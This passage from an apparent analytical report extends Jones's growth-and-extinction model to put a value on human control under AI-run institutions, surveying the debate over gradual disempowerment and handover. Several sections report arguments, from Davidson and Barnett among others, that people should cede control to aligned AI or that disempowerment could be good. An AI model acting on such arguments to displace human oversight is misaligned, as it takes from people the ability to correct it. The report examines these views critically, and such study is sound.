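But AI could also remove existing dangers, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's criticism implies. If the world without AI faces a 0.1% yearly extinction risk that AI would remove, that world's score falls from 325 to 309, and the planner accepts a 9.6% one-time risk to adopt AI, up from 4.9% (own calculation). So a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly risk that AI adds or removes can decide the ranking.

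### The lost chance to correct mistakes

Jones's planner makes one decision and never revisits it. This is reasonable in a model where nothing new can be learned, because society would never have a reason to change course, so the ability to do so has no value.

Waiting becomes valuable once people can learn something after they decide. Economists call this option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Technology Speed Limits* models two ways of learning about a technology, by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up teaches people more, but they can't undo it. Waiting delays the benefits but lets people stop if bad news arrives. The paper cites Jones's model as a case in which the risks are already known. Jones says his analysis leaves out the option of waiting until AI becomes safer.

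An example in Jones's units shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI-run institutions have a hidden flaw which adds 0.5% a year to the risk of extinction, and that the flaw comes to light after ten years. If nobody can fix it, the flawed world scores 272. If people can fix it as soon as they find it, the flawed world scores 326.4. Without the flaw, the score is 341.7 either way (own calculations, with γ at 2, 10% growth and unchanged mortality):

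| | Flawed world | Expected score with a 20% chance of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fix the flaw | 272 | 327.7 |
| People fix it after ten years | 326.4 | 338.6 |

The ability to fix the flaw is worth about 11 units, or nearly two years of life at today's standard. A society loses less than that, 6 units, if human control cuts growth from 10% to 5%. A human-steered world with 5% growth and the chance to fix the flaw scores 332.7, more than a world with 10% growth that nobody can correct.

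It also changes when adopting AI makes sense. People who could never correct the flaw should refuse AI if the chance of it is above 24%, while people who could correct it should adopt AI even if the flaw were certain, since 326.4 is just above 325. The damage in this example becomes permanent only because people have lost the power to act. In Acemoglu and Lensman's work, by contrast, a technology's damages may be irreversible in themselves.

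The AI might fix the flaw itself. Growiec and Prettner's corrigible AI is supposed to do this, and if it corrects mistakes as well as people would, nothing is lost when people no longer can. So the 11 units depend on flaws that people would catch and the AI wouldn't. These are most likely to be flaws in the AI's own goals, since it would use those same goals to judge whether anything was wrong. People can also change course when they shouldn't, for example by dismantling a safe system after a false alarm, and that would reduce the value of the option to change course.

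The option can disappear even if people keep the legal right to use it. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that institutions lose the expertise to challenge AI decisions when they stop using it. In his simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards. Those dates are only illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible. For example, a parliament whose members and staff no longer understand the tax system can't do much with its power to change that system.

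### Who makes the decision?

People can rank futures without a real social planner, just as they can agree that a famine is worse than a good harvest without a world government. But growth-risk models also produce advice on when to adopt AI and when to stop, and somebody has to be able to act on that advice.

Before adoption, the decision may belong to competing companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. A planner could refuse the technology because its risks are above the cutoff, and the world would get it anyway. In the model, measures such as regulating resources or merging competitors can improve matters in some circumstances, but they need a government that is still able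 to impose them.

The lack of a human decision-maker matters even more after adoption. In Jones's simpler model, with γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner switches the AI off after four and a half years. If nobody stops it within about ten years, humanity would have been better off never starting it. With log utility, that point comes after about 95 years (own calculations). Starting the AI is worthwhile in that model only because somebody can stop it. In comfortable disempowerment no person can, so the benefit depends on the AI stopping itself at the right time.

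In Growiec and Prettner's cornucopia scenario, the score stays high because the model assumes the AI does the planner's job perfectly. But the planner can no longer act as an outside check on the AI, because the AI is now the planner.

*Technology Speed Limits* keeps them separate. Its regulator caps how fast a company may scale up a technology and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The paper leaves the questions of where such limits should be and who should set them to democratic deliberation. A disempowered public could still discuss those questions, but no one would have to follow its conclusions.

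### Control as protection and control for its own sake

In all of these cases, human control matters because it prevents harm. Voters can remove a government that stops paying them, and regulators can shut down a dangerous system. Consumption-and-survival models can measure the value of this protection once someone specifies the harm.

If human control removes an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and growth and mortality are otherwise the same, the planner would give up two-thirds of everyone's consumption for ever to keep people in charge. The same planner wouldn't give up 1% of consumption for human control that made nobody safer. If control cuts growth from 10% to 5%, it is still worth keeping as long as it lowers the yearly extinction risk by at least 0.035 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,900 (own calculations).

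The safer AI is, the less consumption the planner would give up for protection. The planner would give up 17% to remove a yearly risk of 0.01%, and about 2% to remove one of 0.001% (own calculations). Comfortable disempowerment is defined by AI-run institutions that are perfectly safe and keep everyone rich, so protection is worth nothing there because no risk remains.

People may also value control for its own sake. The residents of a town might want to elect their mayor even if an appointed one would run the town just as well and nobody's income would change. For them, ending the elections would be a loss. We can't determine the size of that loss from better evidence about AI safety or the distribution of income, and neither Jones's model nor Growiec and Prettner's has a term for it.

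## How much would control have to be worth to reverse the ranking?

We can put a value on control by adding just one number to Jones's model. Let λ be the share of welfare that people lose when they can no longer direct their institutions. (This λ is unrelated to the one Catalini and colleagues use for the AI's own consumption.) If λ is 0, control is worth nothing, as in Jones's formula, and if it is 1, a comfortable life without control is no better than being dead. Jones doesn't run this test, so the figures in this section are this report's own calculations, mostly with his inputs, unless a source is named.

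The planner is choosing between comfortable disempowerment and a human-steered world that never adopts AI. The two are equally good when

(1 − λ) · U(AI) = U(no AI)

which gives λ = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI). This is also the formula for Jones's risk cutoff, δ*. A 5% chance that everyone dies takes away 5% of expected welfare, and so does a certain loss that makes everyone's life 5% worse. The planner treats them the same. Each cutoff in Jones's table is therefore also the value of control at which the ranking reverses.

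### One case in full

When γ is 2, growth is 10% and mortality is unchanged, comfortable disempowerment scores 341.7 and the human-steered world without AI scores 325. The gap is 16.7, or 4.9% of the higher score. If losing control makes life more than 4.9% worse, the planner prefers the world without AI.

A percentage of welfare is easier to picture when converted into consumption. Suppose losing control lowers everyone's flow utility by a fixed amount, L, every year, however rich they are. With mortality at 1% and ρ − b at 1%, the planner in effect discounts future years at 2%, so the loss adds up to L / 0.02, or 50L. Setting 50L equal to the gap of 16.7 gives L = 1/3.

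An average American today has a flow utility of 7 − 1 = 6. Giving up a share x of consumption leaves 7 − 1/(1 − x). The drop is 1/3 when

1/(1 − x) = 4/3

so x is 25%. The ranking therefore reverses if people at today's standard of living would give up more than a quarter of their consumption every year to keep control. For the average American, that means living on $30,000 a year instead of $40,000.

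The same loss equals 4.9% of welfare or 25% of consumption, because a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it. In a standard gamble, someone with a λ of 4.9% would accept up to a 4.9% risk of immediate death to live under human control instead.

The other cases work the same way:

| Curvature (γ) | Mortality with AI | Share of welfare (λ) at which the ranking reverses | Share of today's consumption, if the yearly loss is fixed |
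|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (near log) | 1% | 35% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 10% | 48% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% | 25% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.9% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 29% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 26.5% | 52% |

Jones's table has no row for a γ of 1.5, which is around where harsimony puts people's measured curvature. With the lower cutoffs from Jones's San Francisco talk, the ranking would be easier to reverse, at a λ of 2% when γ is 2 and 0.5% when γ is 3.

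The last two columns define the loss slightly differently. In the first of them, it is a fixed share of welfare, so it grows as life gets better, while in the last column it stays the same. With γ at 2 this hardly matters, because flow utility can only rise from 6 to 7. A 4.9% loss of welfare is worth 23% of consumption today, compared with 25% for the fixed loss. Near log utility the difference is larger, with 88% for the proportional loss and 98% for the fixed one.

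### Why caution about extinction makes the ranking fragile

Today's flow utility is 6, and more wealth can add at most 1 to it when γ is 2, or 0.5 when γ is 3. People in the world without AI also get richer, at 2% a year, so AI only brings forward part of this small gain. If mortality stays the same, that is the only benefit the planner can weigh against the risk of extinction and the loss of control.

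The curvature of utility that makes the planner cautious about extinction therefore makes abundance poor compensation for losing anything else people value. A planner with γ at 3 won't accept either a 2% chance of extinction or a 2% loss of welfare in return for 10% growth. Near log utility, abundance makes up for losing almost anything, but the planner will also take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone to get it. Someone who thinks faster growth isn't worth a few percent of extinction risk, but easily makes up for losing control, must think control is worth very little.

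When γ is 2, the λ needed to reverse the ranking rises to only 7.1%, or a third of today's consumption, even if consumption is infinite from the first day.

People would also pay more for control as they get richer. Avoiding the same fixed loss of 1/3 is worth 25% of a person's consumption at today's standard of living, 71% after 20 years of 10% growth, and 98% after 50 years. By then people consume 148 times as much as the average American does today, and they would give up all but about three times today's level to get control back, because consumption above that level adds very little to their lives.

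Longer lives are different because the ceiling on flow utility doesn't limit the value of extra years. If AI halves mortality and γ is 2, losing control has to make life 29% worse before the ranking reverses. People would have to be willing to live on a third of today's consumption to keep control. The case for a handover is therefore much stronger if AI would lengthen lives than if it would only make people richer. Giving the distant future more weight widens this difference, as it does for Jones's risk cutoffs.

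### If people can have AI and keep control

So far the planner has had to choose between AI and human control. If a human-steered society can also use AI, control doesn't need to be worth as much to reverse the ranking. When growth and mortality are the same in both worlds, the two worlds tie, and any positive value for control puts the human-steered world first.

Suppose that keeping people in charge cuts growth from 10% to 5%, and that γ is 2. The planner then prefers the human-steered world if losing control makes life more than 1.7% worse, a loss equivalent to about 11% of today's consumption. If human control instead leaves growth unchanged but lowers mortality only to 0.6%, compared with 0.5% under AI-run institutions, the threshold rises to 6.4%, equivalent to 30% of consumption.

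So the value control must have to reverse the ranking depends at least as much on what people give up to keep it as on γ. The 4.9% figure applies only if keeping control means doing without AI altogether.

### Growiec and Prettner's tiny probabilities

Growiec and Prettner's model can be read the same way. The largest chance of immediate extinction that their planner accepts is also the share of welfare that losing control would have to remove to reverse the ranking. With a 3% discount rate, 30% growth and γ at 2, that share is 0.001%, or about 1 in 87,000, so it seems that even a very slight attachment to self-government would reverse the ranking.

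In consumption terms, however, people would have to be willing to give up 35% of what they consume today to keep control. That is more than in Jones's model, mainly because growth after the takeover is much faster.

The probability is tiny because, on Growiec and Prettner's scale, people today consume about 47,000 times subsistence. With γ at 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, so even 0.001% of that value is about half a year's consumption. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would be 85 cents a year and a year of life would be worth $1.9 billion, compared with Jones's $250,000. The 47,000 may be yearly consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year.

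If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's calibration, the shares become much larger, but the amounts of consumption stay exactly the same:

| Curvature (γ) | λ with Growiec and Prettner's scaling | λ with Jones's value of a year of life | Share of today's consumption, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% | more than 99% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% | 35% |

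Rescaling doesn't change the consumption figures because it only adds a constant to utility in both worlds. It changes the value of being alive, but not the value of faster growth relative to today's income. The same is true of Jones's model. With γ at 2, if a year of life were worth 12 years of consumption instead of six, the λ at which the ranking reverses would fall from 4.9% to 2.6%, but the consumption figure would still be 25%.

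If AI affects only growth, the share of consumption is a better guide to how easily the ranking could be reversed. If AI also lengthens lives, both figures depend on what a year of life is worth.

### Extinction and disempowerment together

AI might kill everyone, and it might also leave people alive but without control. Suppose extinction has probability δ, and that if people survive, they lose control with probability q. The expected score of adopting AI is then

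(1 − δ) · (1 − qλ) · U(AI)

When these probabilities are small, the planner adopts AI if, to a close approximation, δ + qλ is below the cutoff δ*. A probability q of disempowerment therefore counts about as much as a probability qλ of extinction. If losing control makes life 10% worse, a 20% chance of it weighs about as much as a 2% chance that everyone dies.

This example sets γ at 2, leaves mortality unchanged, and assumes a 2% chance of extinction and a 50% chance that survivors lose control. If control is worth nothing, adopting AI scores 0.98 × 341.7 = 334.8, above the 325 for not adopting it, so the planner goes ahead. If losing control makes life 10% worse, the disempowered future scores 307.5 instead of 341.7. The two surviving futures then average 324.6, which falls to 318.1 after accounting for extinction risk, so the planner refuses. The decision changes when the proportional loss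 from disempowerment, λ, reaches 5.9%.

The table gives this λ for other combinations of risks:

| Chance of extinction | Survivors lose control with 25% probability | With 50% probability | For certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.5% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 15.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 11.7% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| 4% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

At a 4% risk of extinction, the planner is already close to refusing, so even a small loss from disempowerment changes the decision.

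A value for λ also removes the need to classify disempowerment as either survival (λ = 0) or catastrophe (λ = 1). In the earlier example, with a 2% chance of extinction and an 8% chance of comfortable disempowerment, the planner's decision changes at a λ of 36%.

Some writers seem to put λ near the upper end. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, lists permanent disempowerment alongside extinction as a near-term catastrophe to avoid. If that includes comfortable disempowerment, and if he considers the two about equally bad, his λ is close to 1. But he could call disempowerment a catastrophe without thinking it is as bad as extinction.

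### Similar calculations

Nobody seems to have published this calculation for human control. The closest is by Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, who asks how much risk of death people alive today should accept in return for the longer and better lives that superintelligence might bring. He gives life before and after its arrival separate quality weights, w₀ and w₁ (he writes them as q), and finds that launching immediately is worthwhile if the risk of everyone dying is below

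1 − (w₀ · m₁) / (w₁ · m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly mortality rates before and after. Bostrom uses the weights to represent life getting better. They could equally represent a loss of control, by setting w₁ below w₀.

In his main example, remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 1,400, and people accept a risk of up to 97% even if the quality of life stays the same. Equivalently, losing control would have to destroy 97% of the quality of life before a perfectly safe launch stopped being worthwhile. If people gain only 20 years, the figure is 33%. With a 3% annual discount rate, the 97% falls to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much.

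Other extensions of Jones's model don't include control. Tom Houlden's adds ordinary growth while the AI is off and the option to pause for safety work. Harsimony suggests letting AI change parts of the utility function but doesn't try it. The fixed yearly loss used here is one such change. With γ at 2, subtracting 1/3 from everyone's flow utility in the disempowered world is the same as lowering the life constant ū from 7 to 6.67.

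### What λ leaves out

These calculations show how large λ would have to be, but nobody has measured it. In laboratory experiments, people will pay something to make a decision themselves. But the stakes are small and the decisions are personal, so these results give little idea of what a whole society would give up to keep control of its institutions.

People also differ in how much they value control, and the planner averages their losses. If half the population doesn't care about control and the other half loses 10% of its welfare, the average loss is 5%, just enough to reverse the ranking with γ at 2. The same is true if 90% of people don't care and the other 10% lose half of their welfare. A minority with strong feelings about control can therefore decide the ranking, which some readers will think is wrong.

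People might get used to having no control. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. When asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less. People who have always had a say in their government may similarly overestimate how bad it would be to live without one.

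If people adapt to losing control, control must be worth more at the start to reverse the ranking. With γ at 2 and unchanged mortality, if the yearly loss halves every ten years, the first year's loss would have to be worth 60% of today's consumption, compared with 25% without adaptation.

But getting used to a loss doesn't prove that it has stopped being a loss. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) notes that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by pointing out that some slaves were happy. It concludes that losing autonomy is "a harm for which no reward can adequately compensate".

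In Jones's model, wealth can fail to make up for losing control even if control has only finite value. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would add too little utility to compensate anyone who would give up more than a third of today's consumption to keep control. A longer life could still make up for the loss. A right to self-government can therefore be non-fungible in Perrier's sense, meaning that no amount of goods makes up for losing it, without outweighing everything else.

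Some people may hold the stronger view that no gain, including longer lives, could justify taking away a society's ability to govern itself. Others may object to AI rule because it is illegitimate, even if it makes nobody's life worse. No value of λ between 0 and 1 represents either view. The calculation works only if the loss of control and the gains from AI can be measured on the same scale. Perrier similarly requires an AI delegate's objective and the welfare of the person it acts for to be in the same units, since otherwise the difference between them is meaningless.

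## Is the high score a mistake?

Jones wanted to know how much extinction risk faster growth could justify, and he chose his inputs for that question. He never claimed that comfortable disempowerment would be a good future, and he doesn't offer his results as policy advice. One can therefore argue that the high score is not a mistake, and that anyone who treats 341.7 as a judgement on life under AI rule is using the model for a purpose Jones didn't intend.

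This defence works less well for Growiec and Prettner, because they do model takeover. Preferring an aligned takeover to no takeover is a judgement about who should be in charge.

Modellers also can't choose how other people use a ranking. Suppose a government compares two plans for AI. Under one, human officials approve every major decision and growth falls from 10% to 5%. Under the other, nobody checks the decisions and growth stays at 10%. Jones's formula puts the second plan 6 units ahead. Officials who choose it for that reason have valued human control at zero, even if none of them believes it is worthless. Similarly, Simon Kuznets, who developed the US national income accounts in the 1930s, warned that national income was a poor guide to a nation's welfare, but governments went on to treat its growth as a measure of success.

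O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that growth is the wrong aim and that human-level AI will require new economic theories. They would replace optimising with "satisficing", or seeking an outcome that is good enough in every respect that matters, partly because extra income does little for people whose needs are already met. With γ at 2, Jones's model already comes close to assuming this, so that point alone wouldn't lower the score much. But a planner who required some minimum of self-government would reject comfortable disempowerment before comparing any scores, though someone would first have to decide that self-government should be a requirement.

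### The case for handing over

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought questions the assumption that losing control is bad. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better in all these respects. He compares leaving people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and thinks refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a "grave mistake".

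Keeping people in charge could also lead to more deaths. With Jones's mortality rate of 1%, 80 million people out of 8 billion die each year. If AI-run institutions could cut the rate to 0.5% and human-run ones only to 0.6%, keeping people in charge would initially result in 8 million more deaths a year (own calculations).

Davidson cares whether decisions are good for people, or are what they would have wanted, rather than who makes them. He even suggests that aligned AI could increase people's effective control of their situation. Similarly, a patient is more likely to get what she wants if she lets a surgeon operate than if she operates on herself.

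But the patient can change surgeons. Davidson's argument supports letting AI make decisions, but it doesn't explain why people should lose the ability to take those decisions back. If the AI is benevolent and competent, people would rarely have a reason to use that ability, so keeping it might do little harm. A defender of permanent handover could reply that people would act on false alarms, and vaccine scares show that this worry is reasonable. Another possible reply is Growiec and Prettner's argument that competition would make human control unsustainable anyway.

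In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett suggests that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial ethical perspective. He points out that groups have often lost relative power as economies grew. The aristocracy, for example, lost influence through the Industrial Revolution, and people generally don't consider that bad.

The comparison with aristocrats is less reassuring than it sounds, because much of the power they lost went to other people, and their descendants could still vote. If humanity as a whole loses power, that power goes to AI systems. Whether that is an improvement from an impartial perspective depends partly on whether those systems have interests that matter morally. Jones's formula counts only people, so the high score it gives comfortable disempowerment leaves out any such interests.

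### How much control do people have now?

Defenders of handover can also point out that most people have very little control over what happens today. Suppose most citizens of a democracy want a company to switch off a data centre and stop running a particular AI model. They can't reliably make this happen, especially not quickly, because courts, property rights and legislative procedure may get in the way. So people have never had control if it means that the majority gets what it wants. Control could instead mean that something happens whenever all of humanity agrees on it, but such agreement is so rare that there are hardly any cases to test. Some critics of the gradual disempowerment argument therefore complain that nobody has defined what people are supposed to be losing.

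This objection conflates one person's influence with a society's ability to correct itself. Hardly any individual American had a noticeable effect on Prohibition. Yet the United States banned alcohol nationally in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, after many people had come to think it was a failure.

The example suggests defining a society as in control of an institution if the institution changes once a large majority has wanted it to for several years. By this definition, society controls the data centre, since a lasting majority can elect politicians who rewrite the law. Under comfortable disempowerment, society doesn't control the AI, even if the AI currently gives people everything they want, because nothing guarantees that it would act differently if they changed their minds.

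People also have to understand an institution well enough to form a view about it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Elections could still be held, but voters wouldn't know what to ask for.

The definition leaves open how large the majority must be and how long it must wait. Countries also start from very different positions. The Swiss would lose a great deal of control in a handover, while North Koreans have almost none to lose, apart from the chance that the regime will one day fall, and might gain enormously in comfort and safety. The critics are right to the extent that no single figure for the value of control could fit both countries.

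### Self-government for its own sake

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under AI rule, or how people would remain useful to one another. Her objection would still stand even if the AI ran everything well. Amodei makes a similar point when he compares handover to old arguments for autocracy. According to Castro, Amodei wrote that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination.

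People have made this argument about human rulers too. The British politician Henry Campbell-Bannerman said that good government could never be a substitute for government by the people themselves. People in many colonies demanded independence without first establishing that it would make them richer. This evidence isn't conclusive, because colonial rule was rarely benevolent and many people expected to be better off without it. But expected income and lifespan seem unlikely to fully explain those movements.

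Other objections have nothing to do with welfare. Mills reports that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". For someone who believes this, no improvement in health or income would make a handover acceptable.

Anyone who values self-government highly, but not absolutely, has to weigh it against lives. In the example with 8 million extra deaths a year, Jones's planner favours human control only if losing it makes life more than 6.4% worse. People who find it distasteful to put a number on that loss still have to choose between the two worlds, and their choice implies that the number is above or below some threshold.

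Democracies already make choices like this. Voters sometimes reject lower speed limits that would save lives, and few people conclude that engineers should take over the decision. This suggests people accept some deaths in return for governing themselves, although the numbers are far smaller.

Refusing to trade self-government for anything avoids the arithmetic, but few people would accept the consequences. It would rule out handing control to AI even if humanity were almost certain to go extinct under its own control.

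### Fixing today's values for good

An AI that rules permanently has to act on some set of values, and its builders would probably give it present-day ones. The result could be "value lock-in", in which one generation's values become permanent. If an 18th-century slaveholding government had handed power to a machine that followed the government's values forever, slavery might still be legal. People today presumably hold some mistaken moral beliefs too, and can't be sure which ones they are.

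This argument could persuade people who don't value voting for its own sake, because its case for human control is that people may discover errors and could then correct them. It resembles the earlier case of a hidden flaw that people discover after ten years. But a moral error needn't kill anyone, so Jones's formula could leave it out entirely.

Suppose such an error makes life 10% worse on average, for instance because a tenth of the population gets nothing out of being alive. In an AI-run world with 10% growth, the error is permanent and lowers the score by 34 units. In a human-steered world with 5% growth, people correct it after 30 years, so it lowers the score by about 14.5 units. Without the error, the slower world scores 6 units lower, so the planner prefers the slower world if the chance that today's values contain such an error is above 30%. If the planner discounts future years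 at 1% a year instead of 2%, the threshold falls to about 14% (own calculations, with γ at 2 and equal mortality).

The AI might keep learning, as Growiec and Prettner's corrigible AI is supposed to do, and might notice an injustice long before people would. That would remove much of the problem. But moral progress has often depended on people who suffered an injustice and could strike, campaign or rebel until others gave way. If nobody can put pressure on the AI, correcting an injustice depends on whether the AI listens.

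Human control doesn't guarantee moral progress either. A dictator with automated police could make one ideology permanent, and a majority could permanently impose its ideology on a minority. The objection to lock-in therefore applies to permanent rule by anyone, including people. If human institutions are worse than AI at keeping people alive, some people will also die while society is still learning.

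### Could comfort and powerlessness last together?

Some critics think the argument over the score hardly matters because comfortable disempowerment is so unlikely. They disagree about whether humans would keep power or would lose both power and comfort.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that disempowered people would stay comfortable. He thinks that once AI systems control the future and a growing share of its resources, people probably won't survive for long, even if every system follows its instructions. He largely accepts the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which institutions stop serving people once they no longer need them, but he considers their argument too cautious. He expects people and companies that give AI more autonomy to outcompete the rest until everyone else has to do the same. He thinks people could plan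 for their own disempowerment and still get a good outcome, but that this would be extremely hard.

Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within 1 to 5 years and extinction within 10 to 20. On that timeline, people could live comfortably for years after losing control. Twenty years of 10% growth followed by extinction scores about 108 in Jones's model, compared with 325 for a world without AI (own calculation). If Mowshowitz is right about the facts, the model can rank the handover below a world without AI even if it assigns no value to human control.

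Davidson doubts that everyone would become powerless, because he finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose control if their AI systems were aligned. Only a few countries and companies lead the field, so the people in charge could coordinate, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose power. Ordinary citizens might well lose their influence, but it would go to a small elite. Davidson guesses that everyone losing control despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

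He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment, and they would either make steady progress or be misaligned enough to hold the work back, in which case the danger is the more familiar one of AI seeking power. People who lose control gradually would also have time to notice and respond. Davidson spent only a couple of days on these notes, so his ratio is a rough guess. When he tried to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, he found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, people choose AI products that flatter them and adopt beliefs that excuse letting AI use resources for its own ends.

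David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, questions how much protection wealth and political office provide. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he points out that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. Barnett uses the same aristocrats to argue that a loss of power can be a good thing. The two claims are compatible, because Duvenaud is discussing whether owners can lose control and Barnett is discussing whether that would be bad.

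Mowshowitz reads the economist Tyler Cowen as assuming that people will own every AI and therefore control it. Mowshowitz expects many owners to let their AI systems act independently because that gets more done. A person might then own a company on paper without directing anything it does.

Jedlička thinks people will react long before events reach that stage. He argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could set off major political conflict before the technology arrives, just as customers who expect their bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. There are some signs of resistance. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in 2026 in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. But 77% were worried about electricity costs, so much of that opposition may have little to do with human control. Mowshowitz also argues that stopping companies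 from using AI would take far more coordination than stopping its development.

If Davidson's ratio is right, comfortable disempowerment matters much less than extinction in deciding whether to adopt AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI and, following his ratio, a 1% chance of comfortable disempowerment. If losing control makes life 10% worse, that 1% counts about as much as a 0.1% chance of extinction (own calculation).

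However, his ratio concerns drift, and people could also give up control on purpose. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Jones's formula would give the same high score to a rich and safe world ruled by a few dozen people, which is close to the outcome Davidson considers much more likely. Omitting the value of control could therefore distort decisions even if no AI ever takes over.

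### The public dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that leaders of rival companies were pushing back against the support for handover inside Anthropic. Her article also included earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said in February of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A spokesperson said that Anthropic trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

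Amodei rejected the suggestion the same day and said that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks that letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is often desirable and will save many lives. He would still slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

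Most of the remarks Axios collected fit this distinction. A system that decides when a car should brake doesn't govern anyone. The passage about distributing resources fits less well, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei presented it as one possibility and added that the AI's judgement could come from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post didn't address his previous remarks. Axios stood by its report.

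Other writers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds it consistent with every public statement of Amodei's that he knows of. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a 2023 company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubts that the slide had full corporate approval. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that nobody voted for the project of replacing people with machines, and that nobody would if they had the chance.

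The rival companies' position is close to Amodei's. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" at a New York Times event that month. Amodei complained that competitors repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. All of them have commercial reasons to sound reassuring, and Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing over decisions feeds a public backlash. Their statements are therefore weak evidence of what they expect.

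Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies know people don't want a handover, but that the companies have no better plan. One proposal he discusses, by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, would use AI to monitor other AI and keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Even that would require limiting the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to do so. Mowshowitz considers every alternative worse than a handover, except not building superintelligent AI.

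### Which disagreements are about facts?

The Anthropic employees in Mills's report think that humanity will hand over authority and, in many cases, should. The first claim is a forecast, and so is Dean Ball's "silent consensus." Ball (2026) presents the argument as his own view, not OpenAI's, in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from his Harvard lecture. Someone could accept either forecast and still regard the result as a disaster.

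The claim that people should hand over authority depends on two factual questions: whether AI-run institutions would keep people healthy and rich, and whether people could tell beforehand. It also depends on a value judgment about whether good results would make up for having no say. Amodei, Altman and Wang publicly make much the same value judgment, so their public disagreement is mostly about facts, such as which kinds of automation lead to a loss of control and whether any company is doing enough to prevent it.

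Better evidence could bring some of the other critics closer to agreement. Davidson supports handing over control only if the AI is aligned, and Mowshowitz expects human comfort to end even if each AI follows its instructions. Much of their disagreement would probably disappear if they could see how such a world had turned out after a few centuries.

Davidson and Amodei might still disagree even if they agreed on a handover's effects. Davidson judges a handover by what it does for people, while Amodei says that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. If Amodei means this literally, he would want to keep human control even if both accepted that it caused 8 million additional deaths a year.
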